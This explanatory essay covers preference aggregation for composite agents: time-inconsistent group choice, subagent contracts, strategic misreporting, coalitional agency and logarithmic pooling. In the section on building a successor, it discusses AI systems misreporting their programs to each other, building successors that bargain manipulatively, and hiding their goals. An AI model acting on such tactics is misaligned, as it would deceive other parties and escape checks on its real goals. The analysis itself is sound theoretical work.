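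Jackson and Yariv use trades like this to prove a general result. They consider parts that share a single stream of consumption, each with a constant discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function. They assume that the whole also has a smooth utility function, and impose two further conditions. The whole must respect unanimous preferences, and it must be time consistent, which they define as follows:

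- Adding the same first period to two streams, and so postponing both, never changes how the whole ranks them.
- Periods in which two streams are identical make no difference to how the whole ranks them.

The whole's discount factor must then equal that of one of the parts. If it were higher than all of theirs, for example, the whole would sometimes wait for a larger benefit when every part would prefer a smaller one sooner. The whole's utility function can depend only on the parts that have the chosen discount factor. If those parts all have the same preferences, the whole has those preferences too.

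Such a part is a dictator in a weaker sense than Arrow's, because Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies to each profile separately and different profiles can have different dictators. A whole that always copied its most patient part would meet their conditions, but that part would lose its power if a more patient one joined. If all the parts have the same discount factor, no dictator is necessary, because the whole can use that factor and average their utilities. The theorem also applies only when there are more than two periods. With only two, if the parts have the same utility function, the whole can use their average discount factor without ever overruling a unanimous preference.

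Stéphane Zuber reached a related result in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), which assumes that the whole respects the parts' unanimous preferences, keeps to its plans and ignores the past. Each part's utility must then be additive, and the whole's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. If postponing all the options also leaves the whole's ranking unchanged, the parts must all have the same constant discount rate. In Zuber's setting each part can have its own stream of consumption, whereas Jackson and Yariv's theorem also covers parts that must share one. Sharing leaves fewer options for the parts to agree about, so respecting their agreement is a weaker requirement.

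Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three shared streams, each lasting three periods. This table, adapted from an example by Jackson and Yariv, shows how much each voter values each stream.

| Stream | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
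| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. These voters differ about how to spread consumption over time as well as about how much to have immediately, so their preferences can't be arranged along a single line. If they could, the voter with the middle discount factor would decide, as the median part does when preferences are single-peaked.

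### Choosing for other people

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose for a group show the same bias. Sixty subjects chose between pairs of options for groups of three people with different discount factors. To avoid real delays, the experimenters used tokens of three colours to represent three periods. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a first-period token, 0.9 cents for a second-period token and 0.81 cents for a third-period token. In most sessions, subjects saw only what each option would pay each member.

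In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the subject chose. An immediate 105 tokens paid the first two members 105 cents each, while 160 tokens a period later paid them 32 and 144 cents, so the immediate option had the higher total, 210 against 176. When both options were delayed by one period, the earlier one paid 21 and 95 cents and the later one paid 6 and 130, so the later option had the higher total, 136 against 116. Over a third of the subjects chose the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second. Across all such choices, three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and only one subject was consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

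Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this doesn't show anyone reversing a plan, because the subjects made each choice only once. To test for a reversal, the experimenters would have had to ask a subject to choose again after the group received its first-period payment. The subjects also didn't need to think about time, since anyone who simply picked the higher total would count as present-biased. So the experiment is good evidence that many people add up the payoffs of those they choose for, but it gives little reason to think that groups abandon their plans.

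### Keeping to the plan

The published version of Jackson and Yariv's theorem, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), has the subtitle "The necessity of time inconsistency". Millner and Heal argue that inconsistency isn't necessary, because the theorem's definition of it combines two separate properties. They distinguish three:

- Time consistency: if two plans are the same for the current period, the whole ranks them the same way now as it will when that period is over.
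- Time invariance: the whole ranks the futures ahead of it the same way at every date.
- Stationarity: at any given date, postponing two futures equally doesn't change how the whole ranks them.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. The couple ranks 10 now above 12 next period, but 12 in period six above 10 in period five, so their preferences aren't stationary. Their preferences therefore can't be both time consistent and time invariant. If they weight their utilities equally at every date, their preferences are time invariant, and in period five they will abandon their plan to wait for the 12.

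They can instead be time consistent by letting their weights change. Millner and Heal prove that a whole that adds up its parts' utilities is time consistent if and only if, in every period, it multiplies each part's weight by that part's discount factor and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. By period five, the couple's weights are about 95 per cent for the patient partner and 5 per cent for the impatient one. Waiting for the 12 is then worth 10.56, so they wait as planned. Critch's rule for updating weights on evidence has the same form, with probabilities in place of discount factors.

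The original plan implied these weights. At the start, the couple counted the impatient partner's utility in period five at 1/32 of its value, because that partner discounted it that much. To keep to the plan, they only have to remember their starting weights and how long ago they started. A newcomer who saw the couple in period five and knew both partners' preferences couldn't work out their choice without also knowing when they started.

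In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv also applied their result to individuals, concluding that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent. If Millner and Heal are right, this is true only of someone who goes back to the same weights every day. Procrastination also doesn't show that a person has several parts, since a single motive with the couple's discount factors would produce the same reversals.

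### Rewards that depend on the past

Pitis found the same problem in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns to maximise a discounted sum of numerical rewards. Designers usually assume that each reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis asks whether an agent can combine several such objectives into one, as a household robot would have to do if it served two people with different discount factors.

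Pitis assumes that the individual objectives and the combined preferences all satisfy the expected-utility axioms and are time consistent. If every objective ranks two options equally, the combined preferences must too, and every objective must have some influence on them. If there are at least three policies that aren't mixtures of one another, no way of combining objectives meets these conditions for every set of discount factors.

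The proof relies on Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the whole's value a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state. Suppose two futures that begin after the next step differ by one unit for the first objective and not at all for the second. One step earlier, the difference in the first objective's value is scaled by that objective's discount factor, and the difference in the whole's value is scaled by the whole's discount factor. Since the first objective's weight is the same before and after the step, the two discount factors must be equal. The same argument applies to the second objective, so all the discount factors must be equal. A dictatorship is not an exception here, because every objective must have some influence.

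Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step, so the weights depend on history. After one day of play, the procrastinating agent gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because a day of play counts for less than it did the day before. But the agent only has to store one extra number for each objective and update it at every step, rather than keep a record of everything it has done.

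### Is memory a defect?

Millner and Heal show that whether an agent seems less rational for needing to know its past to decide what it wants depends partly on how we describe it. Suppose the couple add up each partner's past and future utility, discounted back to when they started, and keep the weights on these totals fixed. They then make the same choices as if they counted only future utility and let the weights change. On the first description, their preferences over whole histories stay the same, and only the part they can still affect gets shorter.

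Almost any behaviour can look consistent if we let preferences depend on history, but the couple's rule is much more restrictive. Under this rule, the starting weights and discount factors determine the weights at every later date, so the couple's choices could show that they weren't following the rule.

Remembering past choices can also matter for fairness. In an example from Millner and Heal, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends most of her share over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. When they are 70, a time-consistent planner would let Bertha keep her savings, but a time-invariant planner would ignore how the difference arose and divide the remaining money equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada.

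*Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) shows that an egalitarian composite agent can contradict itself if it ignores the past. Suppose Al and Bill both have a discount factor of 0.5. Al consumes 20 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while Bill consumes nothing in the first period and 10 in every later one. After the first period, a rule that always helps whoever is now worst off would transfer 2 a period from Bill to Al. Measured from the start, this changes their lifetime utilities from 20 and 10 to 22 and 8, making them less equal.

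But suppose both consume 8 at first, and then Al gets 12 a period and Bill gets 2. Their lifetime utilities are again 20 and 10. Raising Al to 14 and cutting Bill to 0 would again change those utilities to 22 and 8, but this time the rule forbids the change because Bill is worse off. A whole that followed this rule and was time consistent would have to prefer 22 and 8 to 20 and 10 in the first case and the reverse in the second, although both men are indifferent between the two cases. Miyagishima therefore proposes egalitarian rules that take past consumption into account, but acknowledges that leaving Al in poverty because he was once extravagant may be too harsh.

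The strongest reason to drop the original weights is that the impatient parts eventually lose almost all their weight. After ten days, the procrastinating agent gives play less than 1/300 of the weight it gives work, although a day of play is as enjoyable as ever. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes an even harsher result for people who consume separately from a common stock of capital. Under the original plan, the share of consumption shrinks towards zero for everyone except the most patient person. The impatient people get more at the start in return, but they have already consumed it by the later periods.

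Pitis regards this as a kind of dictatorship by the first period and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent carries over most of its inherited weights and takes the rest from its current ones. Pitis tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play instead of constant play. If it carries over everything, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 from the standpoint of the first day. If it carries over nine tenths, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. If it carries over nothing, it plays for five days and then follows the same routine, which is worth 2.635. Carrying over nine tenths therefore lets the agent eventually act on its new preferences while losing about 3 per cent of what the first day's plan was worth.

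Whether a composite's parts stay the same also affects how much of the past it should carry over. Ada and Bertha were both there when the planner divided the money, and Ada enjoyed what she spent. But when a country extracts oil over several generations, the people who decide how much to leave in the ground die and others take their place. Millner and Heal think such a country will probably be time invariant in practice, because each generation will follow its own members' views about the future, and earlier generations will no longer be there to defend their plan.

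## Would the parts agree to become a single utility maximiser?

The committee with vetoes that John Wentworth described in 2019 never trades in a circle, so nobody can pump money out of it. Wentworth concluded that an agent could do without a utility function and lose nothing. He withdrew the claim in 2023, when he and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of such a committee would gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. They also argued that once the members have made every such agreement, the committee maximises a single utility function.

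### One pizza for two people

In the example, John and David must share a pizza. They have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Someone sometimes offers to swap John and David's pizza for one with a different topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They will swap cheese for any other topping, any other topping for sausage, and mushroom for pepperoni. But John refuses to swap mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy, and David refuses the reverse.

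As in Wentworth's earlier example, we can't treat the unranked toppings as ties. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would also tie with pepperoni, but both sub-agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The vetoes can also block changes that would benefit both John and David. Both would gain by moving from mushroom to pepperoni, but if they can only get there by way of anchovy, John blocks the first step and David would block the second. So they sign a contract in which John promises not to block swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

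This contract can be a bad deal for one of them. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are common and chances to swap mushroom for anchovy are rare, David gives up a lot and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when the contract is signed, that decides whether each promise takes effect. John and David set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

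For example, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table shows how often, out of 64 times, they end up with each topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both promises always apply | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.25 |
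| John's promise always applies, David's two times in three | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Here even the simple contract helps both, though David barely gains. But if they start with anchovy, the simple contract leaves David about 0.3 worse off. No random draw can fix this, because they never hold a mushroom pizza that could be turned into pepperoni, so David has no reason to sign.

### From contracts to a utility function

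Wentworth and Lorell say a composite has strongly incomplete preferences if it prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either, as the pair can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. They argue that in any such case a randomised contract can shift probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the probability of the third.

Once a composite has made all of these contracts that it can, it treats any options it still can't rank like ties. This happens to John and David when the draw lets David keep his veto. They then rank both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom and below sausage, and keep whichever of the two they have. A utility maximiser that found pepperoni and anchovy equally good could do the same.

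This gives the pair an ordering of pizzas but doesn't yet make them an expected-utility maximiser, because it doesn't determine how they rank lotteries. Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch, and it depends on three further assumptions.

John and David must agree about which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no odds that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might work when beliefs differ, much as the parties in Critch's theorem bet on their disagreements.

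The contract must also be enforceable, because once John has let the pair swap mushroom for anchovy, David has his second-favourite topping, after sausage, and would gain by blocking the next step.

John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. At each offer they consider only whether they prefer the new pizza, and ignore what they could later swap it for. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is odd, but think it fits cases where a designer or evolution shapes an agent's preferences in advance. If the two looked ahead at every offer, a pizza's value would depend on the time left and the offers still to come, so they would need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

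### Markets that pass up gains

Wentworth credits the change of mind to Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, who wrote up their conversation as a dialogue about markets. Wentworth argued that a market's purchases depend on who holds the wealth, so no utility function over total goods describes it. Soares replied that the market can have preferences over who owns what, so it may value extra peppers for Alice differently from the same gain for Bob.

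Wentworth then described two possible trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so neither trade happens in a market where each has a veto. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both trades and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than they started with.

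According to Soares, the parts would agree to become a single utility maximiser even if side payments were banned. Suppose the market is equally likely to get either of two offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse happens. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains almost $500,000 on average.

Soares conceded that the parts' utility functions don't determine how to share such gains, so the parts also need some idea of what is fair. Wentworth argued that many real systems never make these deals. The pancreas and the thalamus both use the body's energy, but they don't negotiate over it. Soares agreed that many existing systems avoid money pumps and still pass up certain gains, and claimed only that sufficiently capable traders wouldn't pass them up.

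Wentworth and Lorell turn this into a challenge to economists, most of whom deny that a typical market acts like one consumer. They argue that if the economists are right, someone could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. But contracts cost money to design, explain and enforce. If those costs exceed the gains, the market can lack a utility function even though no outsider could profit by arranging the contracts.

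### Gaps that cost nothing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing strategies that are worse by their own standards. Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that the losses in their example come from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the pair's preferences.

Thornley proposes a different rule, the Caprice Rule. An agent following it rejects a series of trades if another available series would end with something at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. The rule forbids ending with mushroom, so they make the first swap. They may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and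 they still have no preference between the two.

This rule works well for one agent with incomplete preferences, but less well for John and David. If they stop at anchovy, John gets a utility of 1, when keeping the mushroom pizza would have given him 2. The rule prevents results that are worse for both, but it can still leave John worse off, so he would still want a contract.

Wentworth objected that the rule requires the agent to know which trades are coming. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John and David may not know whether they will later be offered pepperoni. Thornley replied that they can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose they would accept pepperoni if offered it, and the probability of that offer is q. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives John an expected utility of 1 + 2q. He gains if q is more than a half, and David gains whatever q is. So they should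 swap if q is above a half, and the rule allows either choice if q is below it.

One reader found this too permissive. Taking the anchovy can never leave the pair with a pizza they rank below mushroom, and it might get them one they rank above it, so refusing looks like a mistake at any odds. Thornley's answer was that this principle leads to cycles. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in music against one in accounting, even if either salary changes by a dollar. By the reader's principle she must prefer:

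- music to a coin toss between music with $1 less and accounting with $1 more
- that toss to accounting
- accounting to a coin toss between accounting with $1 less and music with $1 more
- that second toss to music.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result with a similar rule. Among the plans it now finds acceptable, the agent avoids any that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. For example, an agent that swapped pepperoni for anchovy won't then swap anchovy for mushroom, because it could have kept the pepperoni. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

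An agent like this might still fill in its preferences over time, since each arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Petersen argues that its preferences remain incomplete if it foresees its choices. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water may arbitrarily pick hay. We can then predict where it will walk, but it could just as well have picked water. For choices the agent doesn't foresee, Petersen proves that if no new outcomes appear, its choices among the best available outcomes stay arbitrary. If new outcomes do appear, there is a limit to how many gaps in its preferences can close.

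That limit assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. John and David's committee violates this assumption because it ranks both anchovy and pepperoni below sausage but doesn't rank them against each other. So the limit doesn't apply to the committee that started the argument.

A critic of Petersen's post also objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the rule only moves the completion to the beginning. For a single plan, this seems right. If the agent can use lotteries over plans, any plan maximises some weighted sum of the parts' utilities unless another plan is better for every part. Incomplete preferences would show only over many separate starts. A mule with a real gap in its preferences between water and hay would sometimes choose water over hay, and sometimes choose water over hay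 with a carrot on top. A mule that liked carrots and found hay and water equally good would always take the hay with the carrot.

### Sharing a risk

Economists had studied a version of this question long before, for groups that divide money. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) defined a syndicate as a group that makes a common decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff, and asked when such a group acts as if it had one utility function over the total payoff and one set of probabilities.

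Suppose Ann and Ben can invest together. Each has a utility of −e^(−x/t) for a gain of x dollars, where t is the person's risk tolerance, roughly the largest sum for which they would accept an even chance of winning it or losing half of it. Ann's tolerance is $10,000 and Ben's is $30,000. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $12,000. Each would refuse it alone, though Ben only narrowly.

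If Ann takes a quarter of any gain or loss and Ben takes the rest, both want the gamble. Ann then faces a gain of $5,000 or a loss of $3,000, which she accepts at her tolerance. Efficient sharing always splits each extra dollar between them in this ratio, and the pair chooses gambles exactly as one person with a tolerance of $40,000 would.

Ann and Ben can still bargain over a fixed payment from one to the other, but the payment doesn't affect which gambles they should take. So the pair has a ranking of gambles even before they settle whose interests count for more. If they disagree about probabilities, they also bet with each other, and the pair acts on a logarithmic pool of their beliefs, with a quarter of the weight on Ann's and three quarters on Ben's.

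Most groups are not like this. Suppose Ben's risk tolerance grows with his wealth while Ann's stays the same. A division of the money that leaves Ben richer then makes the pair more willing to take risks, so whether they should take a gamble can depend on the division. For each gamble, we can draw a frontier of the best combinations of expected utility that the members could get by sharing its payoff. If one gamble's frontier lies outside another's, the group should prefer the first gamble however the members divide the money. If the frontiers cross, the answer depends on whom the division favours. Pratt and Zeckhauser show in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* that crossings are impossible only in groups where every member's risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, with the same slope for all. In all other groups, crossings can occur almost everywhere.

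If Ann and Ben had fixed the weights on their utilities and agreed about the probabilities, they would have a joint utility function over total money even without this condition. When members of a group disagree about probabilities, the group can still act as one if they share payoffs linearly, as Ann and Ben do. Wilson had held that linear sharing was also necessary, but *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that it is not always. It is necessary for groups that would form a syndicate whatever their members believed.

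All of this relies on the payoff being easy to divide. Rosing (1970), in *The Formation of Groups for Cooperative Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explicitly assumes that payoffs are in money, which members can transfer without restriction. But the woman with three job offers can't give a quarter of a museum post to comfort and the rest to standing.

### Parts that misreport

Maximising a weighted sum of the parts' utilities requires knowing those utilities. Often only the parts know them, and they may have reasons to lie.

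Suppose the woman's parts vote on job A against job B, and then on the winner against job C. If they all vote honestly, she gets C, which comfort ranks last. But if comfort pretends to prefer B, its second choice, to A, its favourite, then B wins the first vote with money's support and goes on to beat C.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that nearly every rule has this weakness. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the parts' reported rankings, the parts may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win. Then either the same part always gets its favourite among the options that can win, or a part can gain by misreporting its ranking under some combination of rankings.

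Gibbard's proof turns such a rule into one of the kind Arrow studied. To compare X with Y, we move both to the top of every part's ranking, keep them in the order that part had them, and see which one the rule picks. Suppose a part could change the result by reordering the options below X and Y. That part prefers either X or Y, so in one of the two situations it would gain by reporting the ranking it has in the other. So if no part can ever gain by misreporting, the comparisons satisfy Arrow's independence condition. They also satisfy Arrow's other conditions except the ban on dictators, so there is a dictator.

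Using strengths of preference gives the parts more ways to lie. With equal weights and honest reports, B narrowly beats A. If comfort reports a utility of 0.4 for B instead of 0.6, its favourite job, A, wins. But A is the worst job for money, which can respond by reporting 0.6 for C instead of 0.2. C then wins with a reported total of 1.6 to A's 1.5. The woman takes the job with the lowest true total, which is also the worst job for comfort.

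One exception is when the parts have single-peaked preferences. They can then choose the middle of their reported favourites, and no part gains by misreporting. When the woman chose her weekly hours, comfort wanted 20, standing wanted 35 and money wanted 50, so the middle was 35. Comfort couldn't lower that by claiming to want fewer than 20, and claiming to want 50 would have raised it to 50.

The whole can also choose by lottery. Gibbard later showed that, with three or more options, only one kind of lottery rule gives no part a reason to lie and never picks an option when all the parts prefer another. It draws one part at random, with fixed odds, and takes that part's favourite. Such a rule can leave every part worse off than necessary. With equal odds, the draw gives comfort, money and standing expected utilities of about 0.53, 0.40 and 0.50. If there were a fourth job worth 0.8 to each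 of them, all three would prefer it to the draw, but the draw would never select it. They could all agree to name the fourth job, but any part that secretly named its favourite instead would raise its own expected utility from 0.8 to about 0.87.

Members of a household or committee can plainly act strategically in this way, but one person's wish for comfort may not be able to, since it would have to predict how the person's other motives will respond. *Coalitional agency*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, assumes that an agent's goals can act strategically to protect themselves. Ngo calls this speculative and finds it more plausible for a broad worldview than for a minor drive.

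### Keeping some power

In 2025, Ngo developed these ideas into a theory of composite agents, also called coalitional agency. He argues that parts usually won't merge into one utility maximiser because they couldn't trust it. They can't verify each other's utilities, so whoever misreports best gains most from a merger. They can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face, so fixed weights on their utilities may turn out badly for one of them. If they toss a coin to decide whose utility the merged agent will maximise, as they might when dividing a cake, the loser has a strong reason to back out.

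Instead, Ngo expects the parts to bargain over a procedure for making decisions. Each part could control one kind of decision, or they could take turns at random, vote between two options, or let one part choose which other part decides. Unlike a detailed plan, a procedure covers problems that nobody foresaw. Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly.

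His favourite example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. This guarantees each of them at least half by their own standards, but it doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose Alice is cutting a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, and she knows that Bob wants only chocolate, while she likes both equally. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. So a procedure can protect a part against the worst outcomes without removing every reason to scheme.

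For larger composites, Ngo suggests combining three methods. Parts would bet on a prediction market whose prices would be the composite's beliefs, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values, with one ballot drawn at random to set the composite's goals. He conjectures that expected-utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often settle on something like this, but he hasn't proved it.

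A reader replied that two AI systems considering a merger should end up on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. Otherwise, a different merger would be better for both. Every point on that frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so the merged agent would be an expected-utility maximiser, though the two systems would perhaps first toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become.

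Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse controls some decisions and they can't always consult each other, their choices will sometimes conflict and leave both worse off. They could avoid this if one spouse made every decision and promised to give due weight to the other's wishes. But the other spouse would have no way to enforce that promise, and might sensibly keep some power even if that meant some waste. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

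The two sides answer different questions. The frontier argument shows what the parts would choose if they could build any agent they liked and rely on it to do as agreed. Ngo asks what they would choose if they could only combine themselves into a whole, with each part still able to pursue its own goals.

### Building a successor together

Another participant in the discussion described a way to make a merged agent trustworthy, which he credited to Tim Freeman. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want to merge, but B doesn't trust A's report of its own program. A can agree to be replaced by a new system that runs the program it described. Both systems monitor the construction, and when the new system is finished, A hands over all its resources and shuts down. B no longer has to trust A's report, because it watched the new system being built. A and B could merge in the same way, by building a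 single successor whose utility function combines theirs.

Ngo objected that this works only if the program's goals are explicit. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch the whole construction and still not know what the successor will want. Even an explicit utility function leaves room for manipulation. During negotiations, A might claim that it gets very angry without a large share of the cake. If this is false, A may still gain by building a successor for which it is true, since the successor can prove the claim and bargain for more.

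To prevent this, the parties could base the merger on what each system originally wanted, using records of its training, instead of on its current utilities. A very capable system might also be able to guess another's real goals. Ngo doubted this, because a system's ability to hide its goals grows along with its rival's ability to detect them. Another participant thought AI systems might instead develop ways to show each other their internal workings, if the other side did the same. Each would give up the ability to deceive in exchange for a better deal.

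If mergers depend on goals that others can check, agents with simple goals should find it easiest to merge. Ngo gives the examples of companies, which can combine fairly easily because shareholders mostly want the same measurable thing, and the dynastic marriage that helped unite Spain, where the interests of two royal houses stood in for those of two countries. A dictator can also trade a country's cooperation for a personal seat on a future governing council, while a democracy would struggle to agree on who should sit there. One participant worried that this gives everyone else a reason to simplify their goals to join a winning coalition before they understand what they want. Ngo replied that few existing agents would want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this competition.

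## When do several agents count as one agent?

Ngo's married couple don't merge into one utility maximiser, because each spouse keeps some power. We might still want to treat them as one agent, as people often do with couples, companies and countries. Social choice theory doesn't settle whether they count as one, because its rules turn the parts' preferences into a ranking or a winner, neither of which is an agent.

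### The same kind of object at every level

Jan Kulveit thinks we still need a mathematical theory in which a composite agent and its parts are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Such a theory can't describe how the group would behave as a member of a larger group. Real composite agents do join larger ones, for example when people make up a department and departments make up a company.

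Kulveit also requires that the objects represent something like goals, and that the theory be rich enough to describe conflict between levels. For example, a company may believe things that its employees don't, want them to be more loyal, or gain power at their expense. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formal theory of agents and their environments, come close, but Kulveit finds them better at representing actions than beliefs or goals.

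Without such a theory, Kulveit relies on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict a system's behaviour from physical laws, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If the third method is useful for both the parts and the whole, the whole is an agent made of agents. An ant colony probably passes this test, while a crowd of shoppers probably doesn't.

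The two levels can differ even in a simple case, as a reader of Kulveit's post showed. Suppose two players each have a coin and can show heads, show tails or toss it. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and desires would make it better than every alternative. If both players toss, each choice can be intentional. The first player may want the coins to match but believe that the second will foresee any definite choice and show the opposite. Tossing is then her only chance of a match, and the second player may have similar reasons.

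If we treat the two players as one agent that controls both coins, tossing both gives each of the four possible results a one in four chance. But the pair could guarantee any one of those results by choosing which sides to show. No desires would therefore make tossing both coins better than every alternative, so the pair can't be an agent here, although each player can.

### Agents as probability distributions

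Lee and colleagues meet the first of Kulveit's requirements by modelling every agent, whether whole or part, as a probability distribution over outcomes. They draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent's goals are predictions that it acts to make true. For example, a hungry agent gives a high probability to eating soon, and then looks for food. Kulveit likes active inference for a similar reason, because it expresses everything as roughly one kind of thing, beliefs.

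Agents of the same kind don't necessarily act as one agent. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated active-inference agents playing games with each other. They found that the group as a whole doesn't necessarily minimise expected free energy, even though each agent tries to.

In the model of Lee and colleagues, an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A composite agent's utility is a weighted average of its parts' utilities. Taking the exponential of this average for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the logarithmic pool of the parts' distributions. Adding up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, is therefore the same operation as pooling probabilities in this model.

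The model also works at any number of levels. If we replace one part with several smaller parts that split its weight and pool to the same distribution, the whole doesn't change. We could describe an alliance as a pool of countries or as a pool of all their citizens, and get the same distribution either way.

Lee and colleagues then ask whether each part benefits from joining the whole. If part i has distribution Pᵢ and the pool has distribution P, the part's welfare gap is

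Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the part's expected utility if outcomes follow the pool's distribution, and the second is its expected utility if they follow the part's own distribution. The part gains if the first term is larger. This can happen only if the pool's distribution is more concentrated on a few outcomes than the part's, by enough to make up for any difference between the two.

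A logarithmic pool counts as an agent in this model even if joining it leaves some parts worse off. The welfare gap therefore measures whether the parts have a reason to join, not whether the whole is an agent.

### When every part gains

Suppose two flatmates, Joan and Peter, eat together every night. If Joan chose the meal, she would make pasta 80 per cent of the time, curry 19.9 per cent and fish 0.1 per cent. Peter would make pasta just as often, but fish 19.9 per cent of the time and curry 0.1 per cent. The table shows their expected utilities, using natural logarithms, if one of them always chooses or if they pool their distributions with equal weights.

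| | Pasta | Curry | Fish | Joan's expected utility | Peter's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan chooses | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | −0.507 | −1.555 |
| Peter chooses | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.199 | −1.555 | −0.507 |
| Linear pool | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −1.031 | −1.031 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.966 | 0.017 | 0.017 | −0.361 | −0.361 |

Both flatmates do better under the logarithmic pool than they would choosing alone. Each nearly rules out the other's second choice, so when we multiply their probabilities, curry and fish both become very unlikely. Joan gets less curry than she would by herself, but she gets more pasta, which she likes best, and hardly any fish.

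The linear pool makes both flatmates worse off. It has the same effect as picking one of them at random each night to choose dinner, and Lee and colleagues compare it to a random dictatorship. They prove that under a linear pool, no part can gain unless another loses.

To see why, suppose there are only two flatmates, and Joan does at least as well when she chooses as Peter does when he chooses. An agent's own probabilities give it a higher expected log score than any other probabilities would, so on Peter's nights, Joan's expected utility is lower than Peter's. It is then also lower than on nights when she chooses, so she loses by sharing the choice. With more flatmates, the same argument applies to whoever does best when choosing alone.

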